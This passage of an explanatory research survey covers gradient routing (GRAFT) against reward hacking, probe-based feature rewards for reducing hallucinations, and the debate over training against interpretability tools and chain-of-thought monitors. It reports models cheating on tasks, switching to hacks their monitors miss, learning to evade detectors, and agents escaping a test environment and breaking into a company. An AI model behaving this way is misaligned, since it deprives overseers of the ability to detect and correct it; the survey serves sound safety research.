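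With no intervention, the model learned to cheat in most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. With a reward penalty, it stopped using the kind of cheating that the monitor flagged but used another kind, which the monitor would have missed, in about 26% of attempts. Ward and colleagues also ranked the models trained without GRAFT using only what a developer could see, the reward and the number of flags. The top-ranked model cheated 28% of the time.

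GRAFT reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. Before the researchers deleted the removable adapter, the model had cheated in up to 38% of attempts. On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, the final model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, which matched the best alternative. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating without eliminating it, and those models solved fewer puzzles.

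Deleting half of the new neurons might have reduced cheating regardless of what they had learned. To check, Ward and colleagues let every attempt update both adapters and then deleted one. The resulting model solved as many puzzles as the GRAFT model but still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the routing was necessary. Training only on the separate tasks did not teach cheating, but it improved the solve rate only slightly.

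GRAFT's lead over inoculation prompting depended on the environment. When the researchers made cheating impossible on half of the prompts, the model could practise honest solutions on those prompts, whatever it did on the rest. All the methods then reached about the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on cheating too.

The researchers also ran experiments in six toy environments with a model of 135 million parameters. Penalties and filtering again left the model hacking almost exclusively in ways the monitor missed, while GRAFT led to the least hacking of any method. The monitor did affect some rewards in these runs. The researchers had no suitable separate tasks for such a weak model, so they used the same environment and penalised flagged attempts when only the kept adapter was on.

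Models trained with GRAFT still hacked less than those trained with the penalty when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could recognise, although they often did worse on the task. In at least one case, which hacks the monitor could recognise mattered more than how many of those it flagged. When the researchers swapped the recognised and missed forms in an addition task, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time.

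Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, and did not measure how often penalties fail elsewhere. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, compared penalties, inoculation prompting and another use of monitors on Qwen3-4B in a coding environment and a medical chat environment. Their best methods performed about as well as training with no opportunity to hack, and hacking did not rise significantly. Penalties can therefore lead to evasion, but do not always do so. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, researchers still have a limited understanding of how to use monitors well during training.

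### A larger model and prompts that invite hacking

The largest experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of other language models doing long programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. The labelled records updated only the removable adapter. Almost all the rest, about 44% of which still contained hacking, updated both.

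They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that told it to look for ways around the intended solution.

| Training method | Tasks hacked when the prompt invited it |
|---|---|
| No training | About 30% |
| Perfect filtering of all hacking | About 30% |
| Updating both adapters on everything, then deleting one | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT also solved about as many of these tasks as perfect filtering did. This kind of test matters because a trait can disappear on ordinary questions and return under particular prompts, as Dubiński and colleagues found with inoculation prompting. With GRAFT, the developer has deleted the part of the model that learned most about hacking. But the researchers tried only one such prompt, and zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

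GRAFT beat perfect filtering, which keeps the model from learning new hacks but leaves the original model's willingness to hack when asked. Wichers and colleagues' equation for inoculation suggests one way GRAFT could reduce that willingness. If the removable adapter makes hacking more likely than it is in the unlabelled records, training on those records pushes the kept adapter to make hacking less likely. The experiment did not test this idea.

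The result is also not entirely desirable because, as Ward and colleagues point out, a model that won't hack when told to is failing to follow its user's instructions. They offer the result as evidence that GRAFT can weaken a tendency, not as a recommendation for how models should behave.

Without the inviting prompt, the advantage mostly disappeared. Models hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks under every method except training with no intervention and filtering out only the labelled records. The version that updated both adapters and deleted one also stayed below that rate, and its model solved more tasks than GRAFT's.

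### Three possible explanations

Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why the kept adapter might learn so little from hacks that the monitor misses.

The model may explore less because it already earns full reward from flagged hacks and has little to gain from discovering others. This explanation fits the Qwen3-8B runs, in which the two unflagged kinds of cheating never took hold. It can't explain the Qwen3-32B result, because fine-tuning used a fixed set of records and so involved no exploration. It also fails for some of the toy environments, where the model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training.

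If the removable adapter makes all kinds of hacking more likely, the missed hacks are already more likely before the model trains on them, so training on them changes the model less. The adapter would then work like an inoculation prompt. But in the Qwen3-32B experiment, GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter, which the researchers trained on the labelled hacks and then froze, so supplying the trait from a fixed adapter is probably not the whole explanation.

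**Absorption.** Absorption sends more of the update to the removable adapter, while inoculation makes the whole update smaller. Suppose a missed hack would normally push on the model with a strength of 0.99, and inoculation cuts this to 0.1. If the removable adapter then takes 80% of the push, 0.02 reaches the kept adapter. Shilov and colleagues' gradient measurements support absorption in pretraining, but Ward and colleagues made similar measurements in toy environments and did not find a strong separation between the two adapters.

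All three explanations require the removable adapter to learn something broader than the flagged hacks, or at least something that keeps the model from looking further. Ward and colleagues tested how broadly the adapter had learned by giving the puzzle-trained Qwen3-8B ordinary programming problems. With the adapter on, the model hacked 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. Most of these hacks were of a kind the puzzles had not allowed. Deleting the adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%.

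This transfer mostly failed when the prompts differed more from the training format. In four of five such versions, the removable adapter barely changed the rate of hacking, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The adapter had apparently learned to cheat in a certain kind of setting, along with some useful skill.

### Where GRAFT fails

The design causes some loss of useful skill because honest attempts update both adapters. The removable adapter therefore learns part of the task, and that part is lost when the developer deletes the adapter. If the monitor flagged an honest attempt by mistake, the attempt would train only the removable adapter, and everything learned from it would be lost. GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than training with a reward penalty.

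A run can also reach a point where the model only hacks, which leaves the kept adapter with no honest attempts to reinforce. Ward and colleagues saw this in a version of a sorting task where the model could not easily tell which prompts rewarded hacking. It hacked on all of them and never learned to sort. Penalties worked slightly better there because they made some honest attempts worthwhile. GRAFT's main advantage over a penalty is that it leaves the reward unchanged, but this also means it can't help once the model only hacks.

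The separate tasks that train the kept adapter on its own may also be hard to supply, because a developer may not have related tasks that are free of loopholes. Ward and colleagues suggest that easier tasks might be simple enough to check. Leaving out the separate tasks made no significant difference in the Qwen3-8B runs. Without them, however, performance fell nearly to zero in two of the six toy environments, and below the starting model's in a third toy environment.

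The tests so far also differ from how developers train large models. The RL monitors were simple rules, and a language model monitor's mistakes might be less regular. All the RL tasks ended after a single response, and none of the RL models had more than eight billion parameters. The Qwen3-32B experiment covered longer tasks, but it had only one run per method and its labels were chosen at random. A real monitor would probably miss subtle hacks more often than obvious ones.

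A developer with several monitors could combine penalties and routing in the same run, using some monitors to set the reward and others only to decide which parameters learn. Monitors that the model would struggle to fool are the natural candidates for setting the reward, since routing does less harm than penalties when a monitor has blind spots.

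## Using internal features as rewards

A monitor that sets the reward can read a model's activations instead of its text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire built a training method on this idea, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), and used it to teach Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, to correct its own false claims. Goodfire presents the work as an early example of intentional design.

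False claims, or hallucinations, are hard to reduce with ordinary RL because no simple program can check whether a paragraph about, say, legal history is true. A stronger language model can check it by searching the web, but this is expensive when a training run produces a huge number of claims. Prasad and colleagues note that models often represent concepts that they can't report accurately when asked. If Gemma's activations already track whether a claim is true, a small probe could supply the reward far more cheaply.

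### From a doubtful claim to a reward

The probes need labelled examples before RL starts. Gemma writes long answers to questions on subjects such as biology, law and history, drawn from a set of about 20,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picks out the claims that could be false and searches the web to check which have support. The researchers then fit two probes to Gemma's activations. One marks where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination.

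Suppose Gemma writes that Milton Friedman won the Nobel prize in economics in 1974, when in fact he won it in 1976. The method then works as follows:

1. The first probe marks the claim, and the second gives it a high probability of being false.
2. The training program opens a separate context and asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The model writes several responses. A retraction might say that the year is doubtful, and a correction might give 1976.
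3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each response, and a further probe scores the copy's activations.
4. RL makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

The third step uses one probe for retractions and another for corrections. The researchers fitted both probes to Gemini's judgements of sample responses. A good retraction only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty, while a good correction must also supply a true replacement.

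The probe's score is one factor in the reward:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma supplies the other two factors, legibility and relevance, by judging the text. These are included because a probe trained to recognise good corrections won't necessarily detect that a response is garbled or off topic. If a correction scores 0.9 on the probe, 1 for legibility and 0.5 for relevance, its reward is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45.

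Retractions are also easier to learn than corrections, so a model might stop attempting corrections. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the reward during training to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40.

### Still a single score

RLFR scores a response by applying a probe to a model's internal representations as the model processes it. Ordinary outcome training instead gets the score from a program that checks the answer or a language model that writes a verdict. For RLFR to work, the probe has to be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely to be false are in fact false.

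RLFR is otherwise close to outcome training. Each response gets a single reward, and RL makes whatever internal changes raise it. Nobody inspects what an update would teach or chooses which of its lessons to keep. The frozen copy is also given only the text, so if one model remembers that Friedman won in 1976 and another guesses the year correctly, they write the same correction and get the same reward.

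A conventional reward model has a similar structure. It is usually a language model with a small scoring layer on top, which one commenter in the later debate described as basically a probe on the last layer. But developers usually train the whole reward model, whereas Prasad and colleagues train only the probe. They argue that a large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which fail on new responses. A small probe has fewer ways to fit the labels, and it starts from features the model has already learned.

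*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for training a model to write useful practice tasks. The probe again reads a frozen model, so the reward depends on the task and not on the changing activations of the model that wrote it. The paper warns that a probe's accuracy and calibration were not enough to predict whether RL with that probe would succeed.

### Where the 58% comes from

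The main result is a 58% fall in hallucinations compared with the original Gemma. For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained model makes 10 fewer without any help. Placing retractions and corrections into the text as the model writes removes another 35, because the model continues more accurately after seeing them. The retractions and corrections themselves resolve 13 more, leaving 42.

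The researchers also used extra compute at test time to get this result. For each doubtful claim, the model writes 32 responses. A majority vote among them decides whether to retract or correct the claim, and the reward probe then picks the best response of that kind.

| Version | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model with probes and corrections in the text | 58% |
| Trained model with probes, corrections kept out of the text | 31% |
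| Original model with probes and corrections in the text | Roughly 31% |
| Trained model alone | 10% |

The original model with probes attached achieves about half of the full reduction without any RL. Only the 10% in the last row is a change in how the trained model writes without the probes, and it is the most direct evidence on whether feature rewards can align a model through training. The rest of the reduction requires the developer to keep running the probes whenever people use the model.

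The probes also detected only 56% of the trained model's remaining hallucinations. Of the detected hallucinations, the model corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%, but it mishandled the other 42%. Gemini rated about one in seven flagged claims as supported.

A model could also reduce its false claims by making fewer claims. The trained model on its own made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original, averaging 63.4 compared with 63.6. With corrections in the text, the average fell to 59.1, so a little of the 35-point reduction may come from making fewer claims. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections made the rest of the answer break down.

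Gemini provided the labels for the probes and also measured the final result, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes learn the mistake and the evaluation counts it as correct. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand, which reduces this risk but probably can't eliminate it.

### Cost and side effects

The difference in cost is clearer. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search to compute the rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,064. Using the probes cost about $3,818, roughly a ninetieth as much. The $3,818 covers computing the rewards, but the researchers also needed Gemini's labels to fit the probes.

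Labels can be cheap when the judgement doesn't require a web search. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a reward probe to a frozen model with labels for 500 responses, at a cost of about $2.43. In a separate test, a probe fitted to 100 questions scored 0.805 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.834 for one fitted to 1,000.

Asking Gemma to grade its own responses would be cheaper still. Prasad and colleagues tested this by having the original model write 256 responses to each hallucination, then choosing the best one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Choosing with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more hallucinations. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about response quality that its written ratings did not.

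On standard benchmarks, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

| Benchmark | Original model | After RLFR | Google's published score for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 55.4 | 55.2 | 85.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 72.3 | 73.0 | 94.4 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 23.3 | 23.0 | 83.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 26.3 | 27.3 | not given |

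The two-point fall on general knowledge was the largest change among the ten benchmarks tested. However, on several of these benchmarks, the original model scored far lower in the researchers' test setup than Google reports, most of all on competition maths. A setup that brings out so little of the model's ability might also miss some damage to it.

Other checks found little change in style. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. RL changed the model's word probabilities 10% to 20% more on unsupported claims than on supported ones, which suggests its effects were only loosely targeted. This difference also varied a lot between training runs.

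### Whether the probes survived

Prasad and colleagues thought training against the reward probes might stop the probes from working on the trained model. To test this, they selected responses with the probes run on the original model's activations, and again with the probes run on the trained model's. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same. In the essay for Goodfire, McGrath calls it surprising that the probe still works on the trained model, and says the approach has held up over billions of tokens of RL.

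The frozen copy helps explain this, because a change in the model's own activations during training could raise its reward only by changing what the model wrote. Training therefore did not directly reward the model for making its activations harder for the probes to read.

The test used a single training run. It also would not reveal the kind of score drift that Bottman and Oblomkov saw in their bluffing experiments, because choosing the best of 32 responses depends only on how the probe ranks them. In those experiments, the probe's ranking held up fairly well even on the harder puzzles, where the probe was less accurate to begin with. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly about 90% to 95% of the time in the runs that collapsed into bluffing.

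### The objection to training on a check

Developers may also want to use interpretability tools to inspect a finished model, for instance to check whether it is deceiving them. The main objection to methods like RLFR is that training on such a tool ruins it for this purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes the thoughts more aligned and partly makes unaligned thoughts harder to detect.

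In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to analyse that method. Otherwise, he argued, they lose the ability to see what the model is doing when they most need it. This concern has some experimental support. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that models trained against detectors sometimes learn to evade them, although better detector design helps.

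Suppose a developer trains 100 models, 30 of them turn out misaligned, and a detector kept out of training catches 25 of the 30. Discarding those 25 leaves 75 models, of which 5 (6.7%) are misaligned.

Suppose the developer instead trains all 100 models against the detector until none of them triggers it. If this fixes 24 of the 25 and teaches the other one to escape detection, 6% of the models are misaligned, slightly better than before. If it fixes only 20, the figure is 10%. No model triggers the detector in either case, so the developer can't tell which has happened. Discarding a quarter of the models is also expensive, so a developer might be tempted to train against the detector even when that is the worse choice.

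Commenters on a post by Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gave another reason to treat activations differently from behaviour. After training on behaviour, a developer can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations for problems, but after training on activations, there is no deeper level to check. One of them also worried about incentives, expecting companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone had already proved it harmful.

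### Separate tools for training and testing

McGrath accepts that this tension is real and proposes using one set of interpretability tools during training and another to test the result. The testing tools can be slow and expensive because a developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once.

He would use SAEs and similar tools for training. For testing, he would reserve activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model over a longer period. He is optimistic mostly because of how good he expects those agents to become.

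The proposal depends on the two sets of tools failing in different ways. Suppose each of two tools misses 10% of misaligned models. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If the second tool misses half of what the first one misses, 5% get past both. Training against the first tool makes this more important, because the problems left afterwards will mostly be ones that the first tool can't detect. A developer would then need to know how well the second tool detects those problems, not just how accurate it is on average.

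McGrath admits that the tools can only differ so much, because the most successful ones so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. All of them could miss a computation that doesn't fit that assumption, so he thinks more flexible tools, such as activation oracles, would make a more meaningful test. He also describes every solution, including this one, as hypothetical, and says developers would have to test any of them extensively before using it near a frontier training run.

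### Byrnes's conditional defence

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about today's language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he writes that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for them, unless the tools are so good that no problematic thought can escape detection, which he considers unlikely. But he thinks a different design could avoid the most obvious failure.

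Byrnes gives the example of compassion, where a person can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, without seeing or hearing the friend. He concludes that the brain's reward system responds to what the person believes, so the brain already does a kind of training on its own internal states. This training doesn't destroy people's ability to recognise suffering because, in his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs improve by predicting what happens, while the reward changes what the person wants without directly changing the beliefs that triggered it.

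Language models have no such separation, because the same updates change everything. Alex Cloud suggested in the comments that gradient routing might create one by applying rewards from interpretability tools only to parameters responsible for desires. He added that nobody knows whether such parameters exist or how to create them without making the model less capable.

Byrnes does not claim that the separation would be enough. About a week after Goodfire's essay appeared, he added a note saying that if the model had already come up with a deceptive plan and the probe missed it, the reward could still reinforce that plan. He thinks the design would at least not directly push the model to invent such plans. He also observes that human compassion is less reliable in practice than in theory.

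RLFR partly meets Byrnes's condition, because the probe reads a frozen model that RL never changes. But Byrnes wants the reward to respond to the agent's own beliefs and plans, and the frozen model contains only its own representation of what the trained model wrote. This may not matter much for hallucinations, since a false date is false whatever the reason for writing it. It would matter for deception, because an honest model and a scheming one might write the same sentence. Any evidence of the trained model's reasons would be in its activations, and using a frozen copy protects the probe by keeping those activations out of the reward.

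### The case for continuing

Nanda's post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, appeared soon after Goodfire's essay. He does not know whether developers should use these methods on frontier models, but he thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out. Some goals may be easier to specify with a model's internals than with its behaviour, such as acting for the right reasons rather than behaving well only because it knows someone is watching.

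He also objects to treating internals as a special case. Every training method optimises some imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, including training on behaviour, which nobody forbids. Whether internals are more fragile is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tools. Training might break a simple probe but leave activation oracles intact, or break a probe for one concept but not another.

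Nanda expects the methods to work best when the data also allows an acceptable lesson, for example when a developer uses concept ablation to prevent emergent misalignment. Learning that lesson then only has to be easier than getting around the intervention. Prasad and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying it was easier for Gemma to learn good corrections than to get around the probe, though more training might change this.

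How the developer uses the probe may also matter. In RLFR, the probe affects the model only through the reward. A developer could instead put the probe's score directly into the loss and backpropagate through the probe, which gives the model much more precise information about how to change the score. Nanda is more worried about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so. This would probably make the training more effective, but it could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, the developer may still be able to fit a new one afterwards.

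Commenters disputed some of these intuitions. One guessed that training through the reward would damage more probes than backpropagating through a single probe would. Nanda replied that he would rather run the experiments. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, is similarly tentative. It argues for being more open to training on such proxies, while accepting that doing so partly rewards hidden misbehaviour.

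McGrath goes further than any of them and calls intentional design the future of AI. The argument that training on interpretability is the most promising route to alignment starts from the limits of training only on outcomes. A model with bad aims can also produce outputs that developers approve of, so a developer who wants to influence its aims has to use some signal about what happens inside it.

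Supporters also argue that penalizing the cheating an accurate probe detects should mostly reinforce honesty. Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 100 attempts and the probe detects 49 of those. Of the 51 attempts that escape a penalty, 50 are honest. This is a good argument about the first update, but over many updates the undetected kind of cheating can still spread, as it did under the reward penalty in Ward and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

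### Keeping reasoning text away from graders

Developers already try to keep one check, the monitoring of a model's reasoning, out of training. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, in text called a chain of thought, and monitors read this text for signs of misconduct. If the reward depended on how the reasoning looked, the model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning even when it was misbehaving. OpenAI says in its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that it hides the reasoning from the automated graders that set the reward. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal.

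This is close to Mowshowitz's rule, but for reasoning text instead of activations, and it has proved hard to follow. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had seen the reasoning by mistake. It found little sign of harm but said it would expect enough pressure of this kind to make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research reviewed the report and mostly agreed with its analysis.

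Anthropic has had the same problem more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, two separate technical errors exposed reasoning to the training signal for Claude Opus 4.6, and one went unnoticed for a long time. McGrath's proposal would require developers to keep a set of tools out of training, which may be harder than keeping out one kind of text. Even when the check is hidden, training on outputs alone can make the reasoning less revealing, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* showed.

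One argument for training on interpretability is weaker now than when Nanda wrote his post in February 2026. He could say then that interpretability had not yet proved its value as a check, so there was less to lose. OpenAI now uses activation probes as the first layer of a system that monitors all its frontier RL runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then review the reasoning and actions, and AI investigators can examine the full record. OpenAI replayed a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI tested all the layers together, so the result doesn't show how much the probes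 contributed.

Developers may also have to rely more on probes in future. OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text, according to researchers cited in The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it measures during training how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If the reasoning becomes less informative, a developer who has also trained on the probes would have fewer independent ways to notice a problem.

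## Errors that step-by-step control could miss or introduce

Goodfire claims that a developer who controls generalisation at every step can guide a model to the right end point. This works only if small errors don't grow into large ones over thousands of updates. Some possible errors have appeared in experiments, while others are inferred only from arithmetic or assumptions about how models learn.

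### What the tools leave unread

Critics of Goodfire's essay argue that splitting a gradient into labelled parts helps only if developers can interpret every part correctly. Otherwise, they say, the pressure to learn an unwanted lesson moves into the parts nobody understands.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss a lot of the information in a model's activations, and the usual way of scoring them can hide this. The score is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B that reproduced 99.96% of this variation. But a few enormous activations put almost all of the variation in this model along a single direction, which the SAEs reproduced nearly perfectly. Only about 0.11% of the variation lay outside that direction, and the SAEs missed 33% of it, which accounts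 for the whole reported error of about 0.04%. Across the models tested, the SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of the variation outside the main direction.

Better SAEs would recover some of this. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, the remaining error fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a single subject area explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variation than general-purpose ones. However, an SAE may do badly on text unlike its training data. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that the features of an ideal SAE must meet, such as that no feature should turn on only while another is active. Real SAEs met these conditions on their own training data, but increasingly failed them as the data became more different.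 A developer could run the same test on the texts a model writes during RL.

None of these figures measures the share of lessons a developer would miss. The unexplained third could contain nothing important or the one concept that matters. There also seems to be no comparable figure for gradients, which a developer would need to read. Partly for this reason, Goodfire wants to develop tools that decompose a model's parameters as well as its activations.

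The features that an SAE does find can also depend on chance. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting values and ranked the features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a second SAE. Removing the dominant direction mostly fixed this, with 73% to 99.5% of the top features recurring in the affected models. A developer could train two SAEs and distrust any lesson that appears in only one of them.

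Goodfire responds to the critics by proposing to remove the incentive to learn an unwanted trait instead of blocking it, so that nobody has to identify every way a model could learn the trait. Goodfire says it has found ways to change the flow of gradients that training has not yet bypassed in its experiments.

This is a good answer when the developer knows what the unwanted lesson is. But if the reading misses a lesson, as could easily happen with the malice a model learns from insecure code, nobody will remove the incentive to learn it.

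Researchers have observed that tools read models incompletely, but the claim that lessons move into the unread parts is mostly an inference. The nearest evidence is behavioural. Ward and colleagues' penalised model switched to the kind of cheating that its monitor missed. A developer could look for a similar shift inside a model by measuring what share of the change in activations over a run the SAE fails to reproduce. If that share keeps growing, training is making changes that the SAE cannot read.

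### How small leaks add up

Suppose each of 10,000 equal updates pushes a model toward an unwanted trait, and the developer blocks 99% of every push. The remaining 1% pushes add up to the equivalent of 100 uncontrolled updates, which could easily be enough to matter. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned in runs of about 40 updates, although update size varies between runs.

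The sum assumes that all the leaks push in the same direction and that none of them fades. A slightly more general version is

new x = (1 + g) x + 0.01

where x is the amount of the trait so far, measured in uncontrolled updates, and g is the fraction by which the existing trait grows or shrinks at each step.

| What happens to the leaks | Total after 10,000 updates |
|---|---|
| They all push the same way and stay (g = 0) | 100 |
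| They push in random directions and stay | About 1 |
| The trait shrinks by 0.03% per update (g = −0.0003) | 32 |
| The trait grows by 0.03% per update (g = 0.0003) | 636 |

Leaks should push the model in a consistent direction when the lesson is present throughout the dataset, as in the insecure code. Their directions should be closer to random when the lesson comes from chance features of individual examples, like the phrases beginning with "So" in the pirate text. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would shrink the trait. In RL, a trait that earns reward can grow because the model shows it more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce it.

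Blocking 99% of a push may also only delay what the model learns from it. In ordinary training, the push weakens as the model comes to fit the data. If control makes learning 100 times slower but leaves the target unchanged, a run 100 times longer will produce the same result.

Bottman and Oblomkov saw small pushes both fade and compound. In their analysis, the push from a puzzle is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model gives the honest verdict. The push is strongest at h = 0.5 and about 13 times weaker at h = 0.02, so a model that still makes honest attempts can recover, while training has very little effect on one that has nearly stopped. In four runs slightly below the threshold, honesty fell and then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. Honesty also dipped first in runs just above the threshold, almost to zero in the code task. A developer who tested the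 model during the dip would have misjudged where the run was heading.

The order of the updates mattered too. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained from the start at pr/b = 0.92 were at most 47% honest after 160 steps. Three runs that began with a higher payoff and then switched to the same low one stayed at least 67% honest. Judging each update without considering the model's earlier training could miss this effect.

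Updates that look safe at first can also turn in a harmful direction. Springer, Lee and colleagues study directions in parameter space along which small changes do a lot of damage to safety in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026). Suppose u is a harmless parameter, w is a safety-critical one, and the training loss is −u − 0.01uw. Both parameters start at zero, where the gradient for w is also zero, so the first update changes only u. But as u grows, increasing w starts to reduce the loss, so training increases w too. After 10 units of training time w is about 0.5, and after 20 it is about 2.

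Here w grows with the square of the training time. If the harm is proportional to w², it grows with the fourth power of the training time, so doubling the length of the run multiplies the harm by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this for the early part of training, assuming that the starting model is already optimally aligned and that the loss curves toward the sensitive directions. Their experiments do not test the fourth-power law itself.

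A developer who checked only the first update in the example would find nothing wrong. Removing the w component from every update would prevent the harm, but in a real model the sensitive directions change during training, so the developer would have to keep recalculating them.

Developers can watch for leaks by measuring the total change since the start of training as well as each update. Springer and colleagues compute an overlap score, which measures how far the change in a model's parameters lies along the safety-critical directions. In full fine-tuning of two small models, the score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from the harmless ones. It didn't clearly separate them when only small add-on matrices were trained. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) instead averages the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts at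 every checkpoint and tracks how far the average has moved along the directions of several traits. Either measure could reveal a trait that has built up from changes too small to notice one at a time, provided the measure still works on the changed model.

### Tools that go out of date

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested SAEs on two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, under a harsh kind of training. They trained each model for five rounds, each time on text that the previous round's model had written. They trained comparison models on fresh real text. In Pythia, SAEs from before the first round got worse and worse at reconstructing the activations, relative to the comparison. In Gemma, the amount by which reconstruction worsened varied a lot between layers and was greatest in the late layer.

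Refitting the SAEs to the changed models mostly restored the reconstruction. But in Pythia, only the classifiers that used all the features recovered. Those that used just the few most informative features still did worse than before, because the information had spread across more features.

Suppose one SAE feature tracks arithmetic and another tracks pirate speech. A refitted SAE might replace them with their sum and their difference. The new pair can reproduce exactly the same activations, but neither feature tracks only pirate speech. A developer who checked only the reconstruction would think the SAE was working, and would then choose lessons from a list of features with no clear meaning.

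By the last round, Pythia had become much worse at predicting real text, so most post-training would probably cause less drift than this. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found much milder changes when they followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of RL on maths. They fitted one SAE to activations from all the checkpoints to compare the same features throughout. The changes were gradual and mostly involved about ten features. The largest change was more than four times bigger near the output than in an early layer. Many of the features that grew tracked formatting, such as breaks between steps, and about 86% of the growth came in the first 50 steps.

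That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the same tools throughout an RL run. However, Du and colleagues fitted their SAE after the run had finished, using later checkpoints that a developer in the middle of a run doesn't have. A shared SAE also guarantees only that each feature keeps the same direction, and the model could still start using that direction for something else.

Shi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. At each checkpoint, they listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Under supervised fine-tuning, many features stayed on the list, but under RL, the lists from neighbouring checkpoints shared almost no features. However, they fitted a new crosscoder at each checkpoint, and they say that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable. Delisle and Tan's results give another reason for doubt, since the top features can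 change even when the model does not. The two findings may also be compatible, because if RL changes every feature only slightly, a list of the 50 largest changes could change quickly while the model stays much the same.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) compares separate SAEs by fitting a new one at each checkpoint and pairing features that are active on the same texts, accepting a pair only if the similarity is at least 0.5. A chain of these pairs traces one feature from its first appearance to its disappearance. A developer could use the chains to find which labels still apply and which features need new ones, but fitting an SAE at every checkpoint would add to the compute needed for training.

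A less demanding check is to retest the important features on the same set of labelled texts throughout the run. The test should cover cutoffs as well as rankings, because the probe in Bottman and Oblomkov's study kept its ranking while its cutoff failed. Prasad and colleagues read a frozen copy of the model, which avoids drift in the tool but leaves out the activations of the model in training.

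### One reward for thousands of actions

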